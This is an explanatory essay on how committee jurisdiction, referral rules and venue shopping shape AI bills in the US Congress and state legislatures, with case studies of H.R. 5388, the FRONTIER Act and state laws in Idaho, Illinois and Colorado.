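# How committee jurisdiction and policy venue decide the fate of AI legislation

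## What a committee can do to a bill, and what a policy venue is

Legislatures divide their work among committees. A standing committee is a permanent panel of members, and its jurisdiction is the list of subjects it handles. For example, a transport committee receives transport bills, and a judiciary committee receives bills about courts and crime. When a member introduces a bill, the chamber sends it to the committee that covers its subject, a step called referral. The committee can then rewrite the bill, approve it, or take no action on it before the session ends.

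Referral is routine for most subjects, but artificial intelligence bills are harder to place. A bill about one piece of software may affect jobs, consumer safety, discrimination and trade secrets, and several committees can reasonably claim it. Those committees have different members, oversee different agencies and hear from different lobbies, so a sponsor has good reason to care which one gets the bill.

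### One bill, from introduction to signature

The example here is the US Congress, but state legislatures follow broadly the same order. In *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*, the Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the usual stages and warns that many bills skip or reorder them.

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, so an advocate needs a member to sponsor it. Once introduced, the bill has until the end of the two-year Congress to become law. In the House of Representatives, the Speaker, advised by the nonpartisan parliamentarian, refers it to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it and names one the primary committee. The Senate almost always sends the whole bill to the single committee with jurisdiction over its main subject. Referral determines which committees get the chance to kill the bill, though bills do not normally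 die at this stage.

Each committee receives far more bills than it can work on, and its chair, always a member of the majority party, mainly decides which ones get attention. The chair can stop a bill by not acting on it, without a vote or an explanation. Political scientists call this power gatekeeping. According to *Legislative Process*, from the office of Steve Scalise, a Republican congressman from Louisiana, the committee or subcommittee takes no further action on most bills. A chair can also bypass a bill's sponsor, because committees may start their own legislation.

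If the chair takes up the bill, the first public step may be a hearing. Witnesses from agencies, industry and interest groups speak briefly, file longer written statements and answer questions. A bill can advance without a hearing.

A committee changes a bill's text at the markup, a session where members propose amendments and vote on them. The chair normally picks the starting text, which may be the sponsor's bill or a fresh draft, and a member may offer a substitute for the whole of it. A bill can therefore get through committee under the same number with little of its original text. Formally, the committee only recommends its changes to the chamber, usually as one complete replacement text. To send the bill on, a majority of the full committee must vote to report it; a subcommittee cannot do this. Chairs rarely hold a markup they expect to lose, so recorded defeats in committee are scarce,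 and a bill that fails there usually just receives no further action.

When a committee sends a bill to the chamber, it normally includes a written report that explains the provisions, records the committee's votes and estimates the cost. In many state legislatures, a separate fiscal committee, such as appropriations, reviews the cost and can also hold the bill.

A reported bill joins a calendar, a list of bills the chamber could take up. In the House, the majority party's leaders choose from it. They send most bills to the floor under a procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting, so just over one-third can block a bill. For other bills, the leaders turn to the Rules Committee, where their party holds nine of the thirteen seats. The Rules Committee writes the terms of debate and can use them to replace the bill's text, so the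 leaders can undo the first committee's work before the bill reaches the floor. Just before the final vote, the minority party can move to send the bill back to committee.

The Senate gives individual members more power. If no senator objects, the chamber can take up a bill at once. If one does, the majority leader usually needs 60 votes out of 100 to end debate, first on whether to consider the bill and often again on the bill itself.

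The other chamber must then pass the same text, and its committees can also stop the bill. When the second chamber acts, it usually accepts the first chamber's version unchanged. If the versions differ, the chambers may trade amendments or appoint a conference committee to negotiate. They draw its members mainly from the committees that had jurisdiction over the bill, so referral can matter again late in the process. The President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but rarely does.

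Many people along this path can stop a bill, but some can do it more easily than others. A filibuster (the threat of endless debate) takes 41 senators who stay united, and a president must veto a bill publicly, but a committee chair can stop one just by scheduling other business.

### Venues and images

A committee is one of several kinds of institution that might decide an issue. The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones built a theory on this fact in a 1991 article and a 1993 book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They call such institutions policy venues, which the book defines as "the institutional locations where authoritative decisions are made concerning a given issue" (quoted in Ley and Weber, *The Adaptive Venue Shopping Framework*, 2015). Agencies, courts, state legislatures and congressional committees are all policy venues.

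The companion term is policy image, the way people commonly understand an issue. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, describe an image as a mix of factual information and emotional appeal. Smoking, for instance, can be a health problem, a source of farm income or a matter of personal liberty, and all three images can rest on facts. People who lose in one venue can try to change the image there, or they can look for another venue where officials will find their image more persuasive. Baumgartner and Jones call the second strategy venue shopping.

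Civilian nuclear power is the book's fullest case. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones 1991), the proposal for the book, describes Americans in 1955 as convinced that reactors would make electricity “too cheap to meter”. A small circle ran nuclear policy: the Atomic Energy Commission, the industry's experts, and a few congressional committees, above all a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that held exclusive jurisdiction over nuclear bills. Baumgartner and Jones call this a policy monopoly, meaning one set of institutions backed by one supportive image of the policy. Once Congress had made the large decisions, press and public attention fell and specialists settled the rest.

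The political scientist Paul Cairney retells how the circle broke in his textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011). From the late 1960s, environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists used the public hearings on reactor licences to raise doubts about safety. During the 1970s, critical press articles began to outnumber favourable ones. More congressional committees took up the subject, and their tone turned negative. Courts applied the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 to the Commission's licensing decisions, including those it had already made. State and local governments used planning law to delay construction. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 fixed the new image in the public mind, but most of the change of venue had already happened. Cairney, writing in 2011, found that no new plant had been commissioned after 1977.

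Oversight of tobacco moved between congressional committees in the same way. Early in the twentieth century, the agriculture committees handled most of it, and tobacco was seen as a source of farm income and economic benefit. The Surgeon General's report of 1964 established that tobacco causes illness. By the mid-1970s, health committees were holding more hearings on tobacco than agriculture committees were, so members responsible for public health were questioning the same companies about the same product.

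The image of an issue and the venue that handles it reinforce each other. When an issue is settled, the venue's rules determine who has standing to take part, and those people tend to describe the subject in the same way. Each decision they make confirms that description. Baumgartner and Jones note in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* that they can also dismiss anyone who proposes something very different as uninformed or irresponsible. If a rival image gains ground, officials elsewhere who had thought the subject was none of their business see a connection to their own duties. They hold their own hearings and call other witnesses, whose testimony attracts press coverage and spreads the new image, which draws in more institutions. Some of the new arrangements outlast the public's interest, so the policy seldom returns to where it was.

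Venue matters largely because officials can weigh only a few sides of a complicated question at once. When Congress considered permanent normal trade relations with China in 2000, advocates tied the vote to labour standards, the environment, human rights, abortion and nuclear proliferation, among other things. A member could change position without changing any underlying belief, by giving weight to an aspect that had seemed unimportant before. A committee's jurisdiction has a similar but more lasting effect, because it determines which aspect of a bill its members are used to examining.

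Baumgartner and Jones followed eight issues across the twentieth century, from pesticides to child abuse, counting press articles, congressional hearings and regulatory actions. Their record shows image and venue shifting together, but it is weaker evidence of which moved first. For federal crime policy in the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings all rose at about the same time, and Baumgartner and colleagues concede that they cannot identify the primary cause. Choosing issues with dramatic collapses may also have made policy change look more dramatic than it usually is. Jones and Baumgartner later answered this concern with US budget data covering more than fifty years. Among roughly 3,300 annual changes in spending categories, 75 were increases of more than 160 percent, whereas a normal distribution would predict 15 to 20 extreme values in total. This is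 decent support for the claim that policy moves in lurches, but it is little evidence that venues cause them and no evidence that a given committee decided the fate of a given bill.

### How advocates actually choose

Pralle (2003), in *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, studied Canadian forest campaigners who took their cause abroad and found venue shopping less calculated than the theory can make it sound. She agrees that groups look for favourable settings, but much of their choosing is experiment, with little deliberate planning. Groups also pick venues that suit their organisation and identity. They may change venue because they have learned to see the problem differently, apart from any short-term advantage. Ley and Weber report that, according to her article, groups also form attachments to certain venues and so miss openings in others.

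Ley and Weber's own study compared campaigns against smoke from farmers burning grass fields in neighbouring Idaho and Washington. In Idaho the campaigners, a coalition of about 400 members with little political influence in the state, twice went to court. In Washington they began with a collaborative process and then turned to local and state regulators. Both campaigns won tighter limits on burning. Ley and Weber explain the different choices of venue by each group's mix of political, legal and technical resources, the strength of its opponents, and how open each venue was. Their explanation rests on two cases and 35 interviews, so it is plausible but not well tested. It is still useful to anyone inclined to explain a campaign's choice of venue by its result. An organisation with many litigators will tend to favour a lawsuit, and one with friends in the legislature will tend to favour a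 bill, perhaps without looking hard at the alternative.

### A hiring bill read five ways

A hypothetical bill would require employers that use software to rank job applicants to test it for bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the software. Its sponsor could emphasize any of five aspects, each of which points to different congressional committees and different witnesses.

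| Reading | What the text would stress | House committee | Senate committee | Groups likely to be heard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer protection | Vendors' claims about their software, with enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Consumer groups, software vendors, the FTC |
| Labour | Employers' duties to applicants | Education and Workforce | Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions | Unions, employers' associations, recruiters |
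| Civil rights | Discrimination by race, sex or disability, and a right to sue | Judiciary | Judiciary | Civil rights and disability groups, employment lawyers |
| Technology | Test methods and technical standards | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | AI developers, computer scientists, standards bodies |
| Insurance | Who covers an employer when the software discriminates | Financial Services | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | Insurers, brokers, state insurance regulators |

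The insurance reading is the most strained of the five. It would be more natural in a state legislature, since states regulate most insurance in the United States. The civil rights reading overlaps with the labour one, because the labour committees also deal with discrimination at work.

The choice of committee changes the argument as well as the audience. A labour committee would probably weigh paperwork for small employers against fairness to applicants. A science committee would be more likely to discuss whether anyone can reliably measure bias in a ranking system, a question on which software companies have much more to say than unions. Members of the two committees could amend the sentence requiring an annual test in opposite directions, for respectable reasons.

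Naming an enforcement agency does not settle jurisdiction either. In a May 2026 guide for congressional staff, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, places the FTC under the Commerce Committee in the Senate and Energy and Commerce in the House, but also lists it among the bodies that House Judiciary oversees. The guide covers fifteen committees with a part in AI policy. It includes neither chamber's labour committee, but it is only a one-page summary, so the omission does not show that those committees have been inactive.

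Legislatures draw committee jurisdictions mostly around sectors and agencies, but the same AI methods are used in hiring, policing, insurance and cars, so no single committee has jurisdiction over all their uses. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, found that AI lacked “an obvious institutional home” in state legislatures from 2019 to 2022, so sponsors could attach it to whichever existing policy area suited them, a practice they call subsystem shopping.

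## Predicting which committees will receive an AI bill

A sponsor can draft an AI bill with a particular committee in mind, but other people decide where it is referred. The rules for referral differ widely among the House, the Senate and the states. The same text could go to twelve committees in the House and one in the Senate.

### The House refers by provision

House Rule X lists the subjects each standing committee handles, and Rule XII sets out how the Speaker must refer bills according to those subjects. Most of the subjects are broad, such as "Interstate and foreign commerce generally", which belongs to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Rule X does not mention artificial intelligence, so the Speaker always refers an AI bill based on some other subject.

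A single clause can add a committee to a House bill's referral, because the bill goes, as far as feasible, to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* (2020) uses roads as its example. Transportation and Infrastructure handles road construction, Appropriations handles annual funding, and Energy and Commerce handles vehicle safety, as a matter of consumer protection. Each committee receives the whole bill but should act only on its own part. The Speaker can also refer the bill to another committee after the primary committee reports, and always sets a deadline for this sequential referral.

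In practice, the Parliamentarian makes these decisions in the Speaker's name. When a bill's text is ambiguous, the Parliamentarian hears arguments from interested members. Past referrals of similar bills and written agreements between committees about their boundaries also influence the decision. An older Congressional Research Service report, *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral*, adds the sponsor's committee assignments as an unwritten factor.

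### The Senate looks for the main subject

Senate Rule XXV lists committee subjects much as House Rule X does, but Rule XVII sends a bill to the committee whose subject "predominates" in it. *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* (Oleszek 2021) explains that this is generally the subject the text covers at greatest length. The exception is a bill with a tax provision, which goes to the Finance Committee even if the provision takes up only a few lines.

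His example is forestry. In the Senate, the Agriculture Committee has jurisdiction over forests on state, tribal and private land, and Energy and Natural Resources has jurisdiction over forests on federal land. A bill mostly about private forests goes to Agriculture, including its federal provisions. So a Senate drafter has to watch how much of the bill falls under each committee, while in the House a single stray clause can bring in another committee.

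Senators can send a bill to two committees by unanimous consent, but they rarely do. Since 1977 the two party leaders have also been able to jointly move for a multiple referral, but as of 2021 they apparently never had. A senator can avoid referral by objecting to a bill's second reading, which puts it directly on the calendar. The bill would probably still need the relevant committee's support to get floor time.

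### Referral in the states

State legislatures leave the choice of committee to elected leaders. In Texas, the Speaker refers House bills, and the lieutenant governor, whom voters elect statewide, refers Senate bills. In California, each chamber's Rules Committee refers bills, often to two policy committees in turn. The President pro Tempore, who leads the California Senate, chairs its five-member Rules Committee.

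A forecast based only on a bill's text is therefore less reliable in a state legislature than in the US House. In Texas, the most useful fact may be what the presiding officer thinks of the bill, and in California it may be where the Rules Committee sent last year's version.

### Jurisdiction on paper and jurisdiction by precedent

The political scientist David King, in a 1994 article and his 1997 book *Turf Wars*, distinguished statutory jurisdiction, which House rules give a committee, from common-law jurisdiction, which it gains through past referrals. He chose the second term by analogy with judges who follow earlier decisions. He argued that committees gain most new subjects by precedent, and that the House's big rewrites of its jurisdiction rules largely wrote down what precedent had already settled.

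An ambitious chair can claim a subject that no committee controls. The committee holds hearings on it and builds expertise, and its members then introduce bills that connect it to something the committee already handles. When the Parliamentarian has to refer an ambiguous bill, the committee can point to that record.

Congress's own rules fit this account. According to the Parliamentarian's notes in the *Rules of the House of Representatives*, a committee gains jurisdiction over a public bill referred to it by mistake if nobody corrects the referral. When the House created a permanent Committee on Homeland Security in 2005, the Speaker had to announce that referrals to its temporary predecessor would not count as precedent. In 1977 the Senate allowed challenges to committee amendments that covered matters outside the committee's jurisdiction. Senator Howard Cannon explained that committees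 had used such amendments to expand their jurisdiction, because later bills on the same provision would go to them.

Holding hearings on AI gives a committee a weaker claim to AI bills than past referrals do, because a committee needs only oversight jurisdiction to investigate a subject but needs legislative jurisdiction to receive and report bills on it.

In the Congress of 2025–2026, the House Judiciary Committee has a Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, Artificial Intelligence, and the Internet. The name does not change the committee's jurisdiction under Rule X, because each full committee defines its own subcommittees. On September 18, 2025, the subcommittee questioned four witnesses about state AI laws and federal preemption. Its chair, Darrell Issa, said the hearing would perhaps be the last "in a long series of AI hearings" before members marked up several bills, according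 to the transcript, *AI at a Crossroads* (House Committee on the Judiciary, 2025).

If hearings won jurisdiction quickly, Judiciary should have been well placed to receive bills on preemption. It did receive H.R. 5388, a preemption bill introduced two days earlier, but only as one of eleven additional committees. Ten months later the FRONTIER Act, which also preempts state law, did not go to Judiciary at all. These referrals are weak evidence against King, whose argument is about precedents that build up over years, but they are enough to show that "Artificial Intelligence" in a subcommittee's name is a poor guide to where an AI bill will go.

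### Which federal committee has which AI subject

Five House committees have the most regular claims on AI bills.

| House committee | AI subjects within its reach | Limits | Senate counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy and Commerce | Commercial AI products, consumer protection, health uses, communications, electricity for data centres | No general claim on technical standards, insurance or securities | Mainly Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
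| Science, Space, and Technology | AI research, test methods, technical standards | Duties on companies usually bring in Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Judiciary | Copyright and patents, lawsuits, criminal law, antitrust, civil liberties | No general claim on the regulation of products | Judiciary |
| Financial Services | AI in lending, insurance, securities trading and housing | Confined largely to those industries | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs |
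| Armed Services | Military AI and defence research | Little claim on civilian models | Armed Services |

Some of these limits are accidents of history. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops test methods and voluntary standards for AI, is part of the Commerce Department. But in the House, the Science Committee has jurisdiction over it, because in 1958 members moved NIST, then called the Bureau of Standards, out of the commerce committee's jurisdiction. A bill that gives work to the Secretary of Commerce may therefore go to Energy and Commerce, to Science or to both, depending on the work. Financial Services similarly gained insurance and securities from the commerce committee in 2001.

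The two chambers also divide subjects differently. Export controls, which Congress might use to keep advanced AI chips or models from rival countries, belong to the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House, while the Future of Life Institute lists them under the Banking Committee in the Senate. An advocate for an export bill would have to persuade foreign policy specialists in one chamber and banking specialists in the other.

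The House Committee on Energy and Commerce can take up AI-related bills on unexpected subjects. In September 2026, according to the committee, its environment subcommittee examined a draft bill to protect households from the water costs of data centres. Someone tracking only bills with "artificial intelligence" in the title would have missed it.

### H.R. 5388: twelve committees

Rep. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced H.R. 5388, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), on September 16, 2025. It would bar states for five years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI and would require the President to write a national AI action plan. *Baumgartner Introduces Bill to Codify Trump Executive Order* (2025), published by his office, presented the halt on state laws as a central purpose.

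The action record reproduced by the unofficial bill tracker congress.wiki lists Science as the primary committee. Three of the eleven additional committees handle security and foreign policy: Armed Services, Foreign Affairs and Homeland Security. The others are Judiciary, Energy and Commerce, Financial Services, Education and Workforce, Small Business, Transportation and Infrastructure, Veterans' Affairs, and Oversight and Government Reform. The record doesn't include reasons for the referrals, so the matches below are inferences from the bill's text and Rule X.

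| Provision | What it would do | Committees it probably brought in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 5(a) | Put White House science, technology and security advisers in charge of the plan | Science |
| Section 5(c)(1) | Have the plan identify barriers to AI in federal procurement, licensing and reporting | Oversight and Government Reform |
| Section 5(c)(2)–(3) | Set goals for AI research and testing, and align federal practice with NIST standards | Science |
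| Section 5(c)(4) | Plan for infrastructure security and national-security uses | Homeland Security, Armed Services |
| Section 5(c)(5) | Reduce compliance burdens on small businesses | Small Business |
| Section 5(d) | Make agencies review, and where appropriate rescind, actions under President Biden's 2023 AI order | Foreign Affairs, Veterans' Affairs, Transportation and Infrastructure, Financial Services, Education and Workforce |
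| Section 6 | Suspend state laws that regulate AI | Energy and Commerce, Judiciary |

Section 5(d) is the easiest to overlook, but it probably added the most committees to the list. The bill contains no provision about veterans, banks or roads, but section 5(d) would direct the departments of Veterans Affairs, Treasury, Transportation, State and Labor, among others, to revisit the work the 2023 order assigned them. This explanation doesn't fit every case, since the order also gave the Department of Agriculture a task and the Agriculture Committee did not receive the bill. Section 6 could also explain some of the same referrals, because states regulate AI in hiring and insurance.

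The bill's text helps explain why Science received the primary referral, even though the sponsor promoted the bill as a halt on state regulation. Section 5 is roughly twice as long as section 6, and most of its research and standards provisions fall within Science's subjects. Baumgartner sits on Judiciary and its AI subcommittee, so his own seats don't explain the referral. Plural Policy's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) lists only one later action, a referral to a subcommittee in December 2025.

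### The FRONTIER Act: two committees

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on July 23, 2026. It would make the largest developers of frontier AI publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside assessment. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists a referral to Energy and Commerce first and to Science in addition. The bill is still pending in Energy and Commerce.

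It went to ten fewer committees than H.R. 5388, even though it is much longer and would impose far heavier duties. Several drafting choices help explain the difference.

- **One department runs the programme.** A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the assessors. H.R. 5388 would send instructions across the whole government.
- **The definitions use Energy and Commerce's own subject.** Six of the 22 contain the phrase "interstate or foreign commerce". Drafters also use that phrase to establish Congress's constitutional power to act, so it may not have been there for the Parliamentarian's benefit.
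- **The preemption is narrow.** It covers state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how employers or insurers use AI, which leaves the committees for those subjects with little to claim.
- **The registration fee only covers costs.** A tax on developers would probably have brought in Ways and Means, and in the Senate it would have sent the bill to Finance.

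The bill is one part of the sponsors' earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which also dealt with the workforce, education, research and international cooperation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). If the sponsors had introduced the whole draft, it would probably have gone to at least two more committees, Education and Workforce and Foreign Affairs. Scott Peters, a cosponsor, called the narrower version "a targeted bill" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

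The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology probably received the bill because the bill includes provisions on methods for assessing models. The committee also had a recent precedent in a separate AI security bill, which it voted 29–0 to report in June 2026. For that bill, the committee used a substitute text from Obernolte, who chairs its research subcommittee.

Judiciary's absence from the referral is harder to explain. The bill would shield licensed assessors from most lawsuits, create a new federal claim against them, give one federal court exclusive power to review emergency orders, and set prison terms of up to ten years for wilful violations. These are all usual Judiciary subjects. Another clause would exempt assessment reports from public-records requests, which would normally interest Oversight and Government Reform. Someone reading the bill strictly, provision by provision,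 would have predicted four committees. The Parliamentarian may have treated these clauses as incidental to regulating commerce. Judiciary could still receive the bill later through a sequential referral.

The bill also shows that lists of report recipients are a poor guide to which committees will receive a bill. Section 8 would send notice of emergency orders to the Judiciary Committee, which did not receive the bill. The Science Committee did receive it, though it is on neither list of recipients. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Rules of the Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2025) lists four of the six sponsors as members. That fits the unwritten rule about sponsors' assignments, but the bill's text alone would have been enough to send it to that committee.

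### Forecasting a referral from a draft

The two cases suggest a procedure for the House, with one extra step for the Senate.

1. List every provision that creates a duty, power, right or penalty. Give little weight to findings, statements of policy and lists of report recipients.
2. Beside each provision, write the agency that would act and any statute it would amend. The committee that produced a statute normally receives bills to amend it.
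3. Match each entry to a subject in Rule X, using the Parliamentarian's notes as well as the rule.
4. Search for open-ended language, such as "all agencies" or "any law or regulation" of a state. Count every committee it could reach.
5. Check for taxes and tariffs.
6. Find the closest earlier bills and read their action records. The first page of H.R. 5388 as printed names only Science. Narrow bills make better precedents than broad ones, because a broad bill's referral may turn on a subject the new draft lacks.
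7. For the Senate, measure how much of the text each subject occupies and pick the longest, unless there is a revenue provision. Both bills here would probably go to Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

The result should be one likely primary committee, with probable additional committees listed separately from possible ones. Step 3 would have predicted too many committees for the FRONTIER Act, and skipping step 4 would have made the list for H.R. 5388 too short.

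A forecast may be wrong if similar bills have gone to different primary committees or if two careful readers disagree about the draft's main subject. In either case, a member's office should ask the Parliamentarian before introduction. A bill that stays "at the desk" without a referral after introduction may have an unresolved jurisdictional dispute. Even after referral, a substitute text that adds a new agency or a new class of state laws can upset the forecast, because the Speaker can then bring in another committee. Forecasts can also become outdated because the House adopts new rules every two years, and a committee can lose a subject on the first day of a Congress.

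## Framing an AI bill for a particular policy area

The wording that steers a bill toward a committee also affects how members vote on it. A labour committee is more likely to split by party over a hiring bill about racial discrimination than over one about notice to applicants. Jacobson and colleagues looked for this effect in the first state laws to regulate AI, and found that some sponsors kept both parties' support by moving a bill away from the subject that had started an argument.

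Sponsors of AI bills could fit them to a friendlier policy subsystem through their choice of problem, remedy and witnesses, a practice called subsystem shopping. A policy subsystem consists of the officials, interest groups and experts who regularly deal with one policy area, such as insurance or criminal justice. An established subsystem has familiar arguments and remedies, and the political parties often have fixed positions on its issues.

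Unlike venue shopping, which changes the institution that decides, subsystem shopping changes what members believe they are deciding about, and it can happen without a bill leaving its committee.

### How the study worked

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators. Offices in 44 states took part, 129 in all, a response rate of about 2 percent. None were in California or Texas. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators.

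For the case studies, Jacobson and colleagues started from a list of 19 AI laws that states enacted from 2019 to 2022. Most of these set up studies, built up agencies or encouraged innovation. Six regulated AI, and the study covers five of them, leaving out an Alabama facial-recognition law because too few records were accessible. Two Illinois laws are treated as one case, for a total of four. For each case, the researchers traced the bill's history, read testimony and speeches, and compared committee and floor votes. They excluded laws on autonomous vehicles and general data privacy.

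### Idaho: the bias test goes, the open records stay

Many Idaho counties use tools that score people awaiting trial on how likely they are to miss court or commit another crime. Judges may consider the score when they set bail. As introduced in February 2019, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) would have barred the state and its counties from using such an algorithm until testing had shown it to be "free of bias". The bill defined this to mean that the algorithm predicted equally well for people in groups protected by discrimination law and for everyone else, and that its errors were balanced between them. Whoever used the algorithm would have had to publish a validation report. A separate clause would have opened the tool's records to the public and stopped its makers from using trade secrecy to withhold evidence in criminal cases.

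The House Judiciary, Rules and Administration Committee heard the bill on February 19. Supporters warned that the algorithms could introduce racial bias. Representative Hartgen replied that the tools did not consider race or nationality. Mark Manweiler, representing the state's criminal defence lawyers, also opposed the bill. He thought the existing bail system was unfair to people without money, saw the tools as a way to replace it, and called algorithmic bias "a theoretical potential problem".

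The sponsor, Republican Greg Chaney, then argued instead that, whatever members thought about race, nobody could see how much weight a tool gave each factor. Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, told the committee to require transparency even if it did nothing else. The committee narrowly passed the bill, and Chaney offered to amend it. The Idaho Legislature's *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118* (2019), which he moved, replaced the entire operative text with transparency rules.

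The opposition almost disappeared, and Plural Policy's *H 118* (2019) records a 66–2 House vote with Hartgen in favour. The Senate's judiciary committee sent the bill for further amendment, the Senate passed it 33–0, and the House accepted the changes 60–0.

The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019) has no bias test, does not ban untested tools and does not require tools to be validated. It is stronger than the original in letting parties to a criminal case review the calculations behind the defendant's score, and in extending the ban on makers' trade secrecy claims to civil cases.

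The two judiciary committees handled the bill from start to finish, so the venue never changed. Jacobson and colleagues argue that the bill's policy area still shifted, from criminal justice to government use of technology. As part of their evidence, they note that members who had opposed the bill became interested when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) testified about a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions.

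Two sources complicate this account. In MuckRock's *Idaho transparency bill would increase public access to pretrial risk tools*, Chaney said the committee had become "bogged down" in how to validate a tool for bias. The test may have failed because it was hard to administer, regardless of the politics of race. The conservative Idaho Freedom Foundation was already treating the bill as a transparency measure before the hearing. Its analysis, *House Bill 118* (Haunschild, 2019), scored the original text favourably for opening government information to the public. The amendment seems to have removed an obstacle for some members, while others had liked the transparency provisions all along.

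The coalition behind HB 118 was also unusual. Risk scores can lead judges to release people without bail, which threatens bail insurers' business. Clayton helped draft the bill, and a hearing summary from the Colorado General Assembly (2019) lists him as a witness against a Colorado bail reform bill that same year. The ACLU of Idaho backed HB 118 for different reasons. It wanted yearly validation and proof that the tools did not preserve bias. It got neither, but its *2019 Legislative Report* (2019) counted the law as a win for transparency.

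### Illinois: from notice to race data

Jaime Andrade, a Democratic state representative from Chicago, learned in a graduate class that employers were using software to judge applicants' expressions in recorded interviews, according to TechTarget's *A backlash emerges over automated interviewing*. His 2019 bill required employers to tell applicants about the software, explain how it worked and get their consent. Andrade chaired the House committee on cybersecurity, data analytics and IT, but the bill went to Labor and Commerce. That committee held no debate and approved the bill 25–0, as the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 2557* (2019) shows.

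On the House floor, Representative Williams, a Democrat, argued that both parties could support notification for any technology, and Representative Davidsmeyer, a Republican, agreed. Mary Flowers, another Chicago Democrat, criticized the bill most sharply. She thought it would give employers an excuse to use discriminatory software. "You're giving them a way out," she told Andrade. The House passed the bill 101–3, with four members voting present.

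The House version required employers to delete videos within 30 days of the end of hiring. The Illinois Chamber of Commerce's lobbyist then asked for a change, arguing that employers could use the recordings to improve the software. The Senate amendment required deletion only if an applicant asked for it, and removed the requirements for written notice and written consent. The Senate's labour committee had approved the bill 15–0, and the full Senate passed it 58–0. The House accepted the amended version 115–0.

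In February 2020, Andrade introduced *HB4977*, which would have required employers to report applicants' race. He filed the same proposal in 2021 as HB 53, which became Illinois *Public Act 102-0047*. Employers that rely solely on AI analysis of video interviews to choose whom to meet in person must report each year the race and ethnicity of those they select, those they reject and those they hire. The reports go to the Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity, which must tell the governor and legislature whether the data show racial bias. The act contains no penalty. Because of the word "solely", an employer could probably avoid reporting by having a person take some part in the decision.

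The committees were different this time. The House sent the bill to its technology committee, although Labor and Commerce had handled the statute it amended. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended the reporting duty there as "dipping our toe in the water". The committee approved the bill 12–0, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 53* (2021), and the full House passed it 112–5. The Senate sent it to Judiciary, which approved it 6–3, and the full Senate passed it 43–11.

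Jacobson and colleagues attribute what they see as an emerging party divide to racial bias again being framed as the problem and to the new burden on business. This reading fits the Senate better than the House, where opposition rose only from three votes to five. The change of committee alone doesn't explain much, since at least eight of the eleven senators who voted no on the floor had not voted no in Judiciary. But the subject and the committee changed together, so the record isn't enough to separate their effects.

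### Colorado: a mild law splits the parties and a strict one doesn't

In 2021 and 2022, the Colorado legislature passed two AI laws with very different party votes. The first, S 169, addressed discrimination in insurance by requiring insurers to test their own algorithms and report the results. Jacobson and colleagues describe the law as lacking enforcement.

At the hearings, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for drastic changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organisations supported it. No academics testified. Legislators argued about how much racial bias there was in insurance, whether AI contributed to it, and whether the market or the state should correct it. The bill passed on a party-line vote, with Republicans opposed.

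The second, S 113, was stricter. It temporarily stopped police and public schools from buying facial recognition, imposed interim rules and set up a working group to develop permanent ones. Some of the most vocal Republican opponents of the insurance bill voted for S 113.

Six academics testified, all in favour. The only opposing witnesses came from the Security Industry Association and Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that was founded in 2017 and had little lobbying experience. Users of the technology were divided. A representative of the state's police chiefs encouraged a pause until there were rules and guidance, while the head of an information-sharing consortium argued that the tools could improve public safety under reasonable policies.

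Jacobson and colleagues attribute much of the difference to subsystem shopping. By covering schools as well as police, the sponsors kept the bill out of the usual party fight over crime. But it may matter more that the insurance law put duties on private companies, while the facial-recognition law put them on government bodies. A Republican could consistently oppose the first and support the second, because both positions limit what government does. The police chiefs' support for a pause would have made it even easier to vote for the second.

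The study does not report which committees heard either Colorado bill, so the comparison is useful evidence about framing but hardly any about committees.

### Where the parties start out

Legislators answered survey questions about whether the risks of AI outweighed the benefits in five uses. The last column of the table is inferred from the subject of each use, since committee names and boundaries vary by state.

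| Use of AI | Democrats who saw more risk than benefit | Republicans who saw more risk than benefit | Where a state bill would probably go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police use | 51% | 18% | Judiciary or public safety |
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | Mainly a federal matter |
| Automation of jobs | 30% | 18% | Labour |
| Personalised recommendations, as on social media | 53% | 48% | Commerce, consumer protection or technology |
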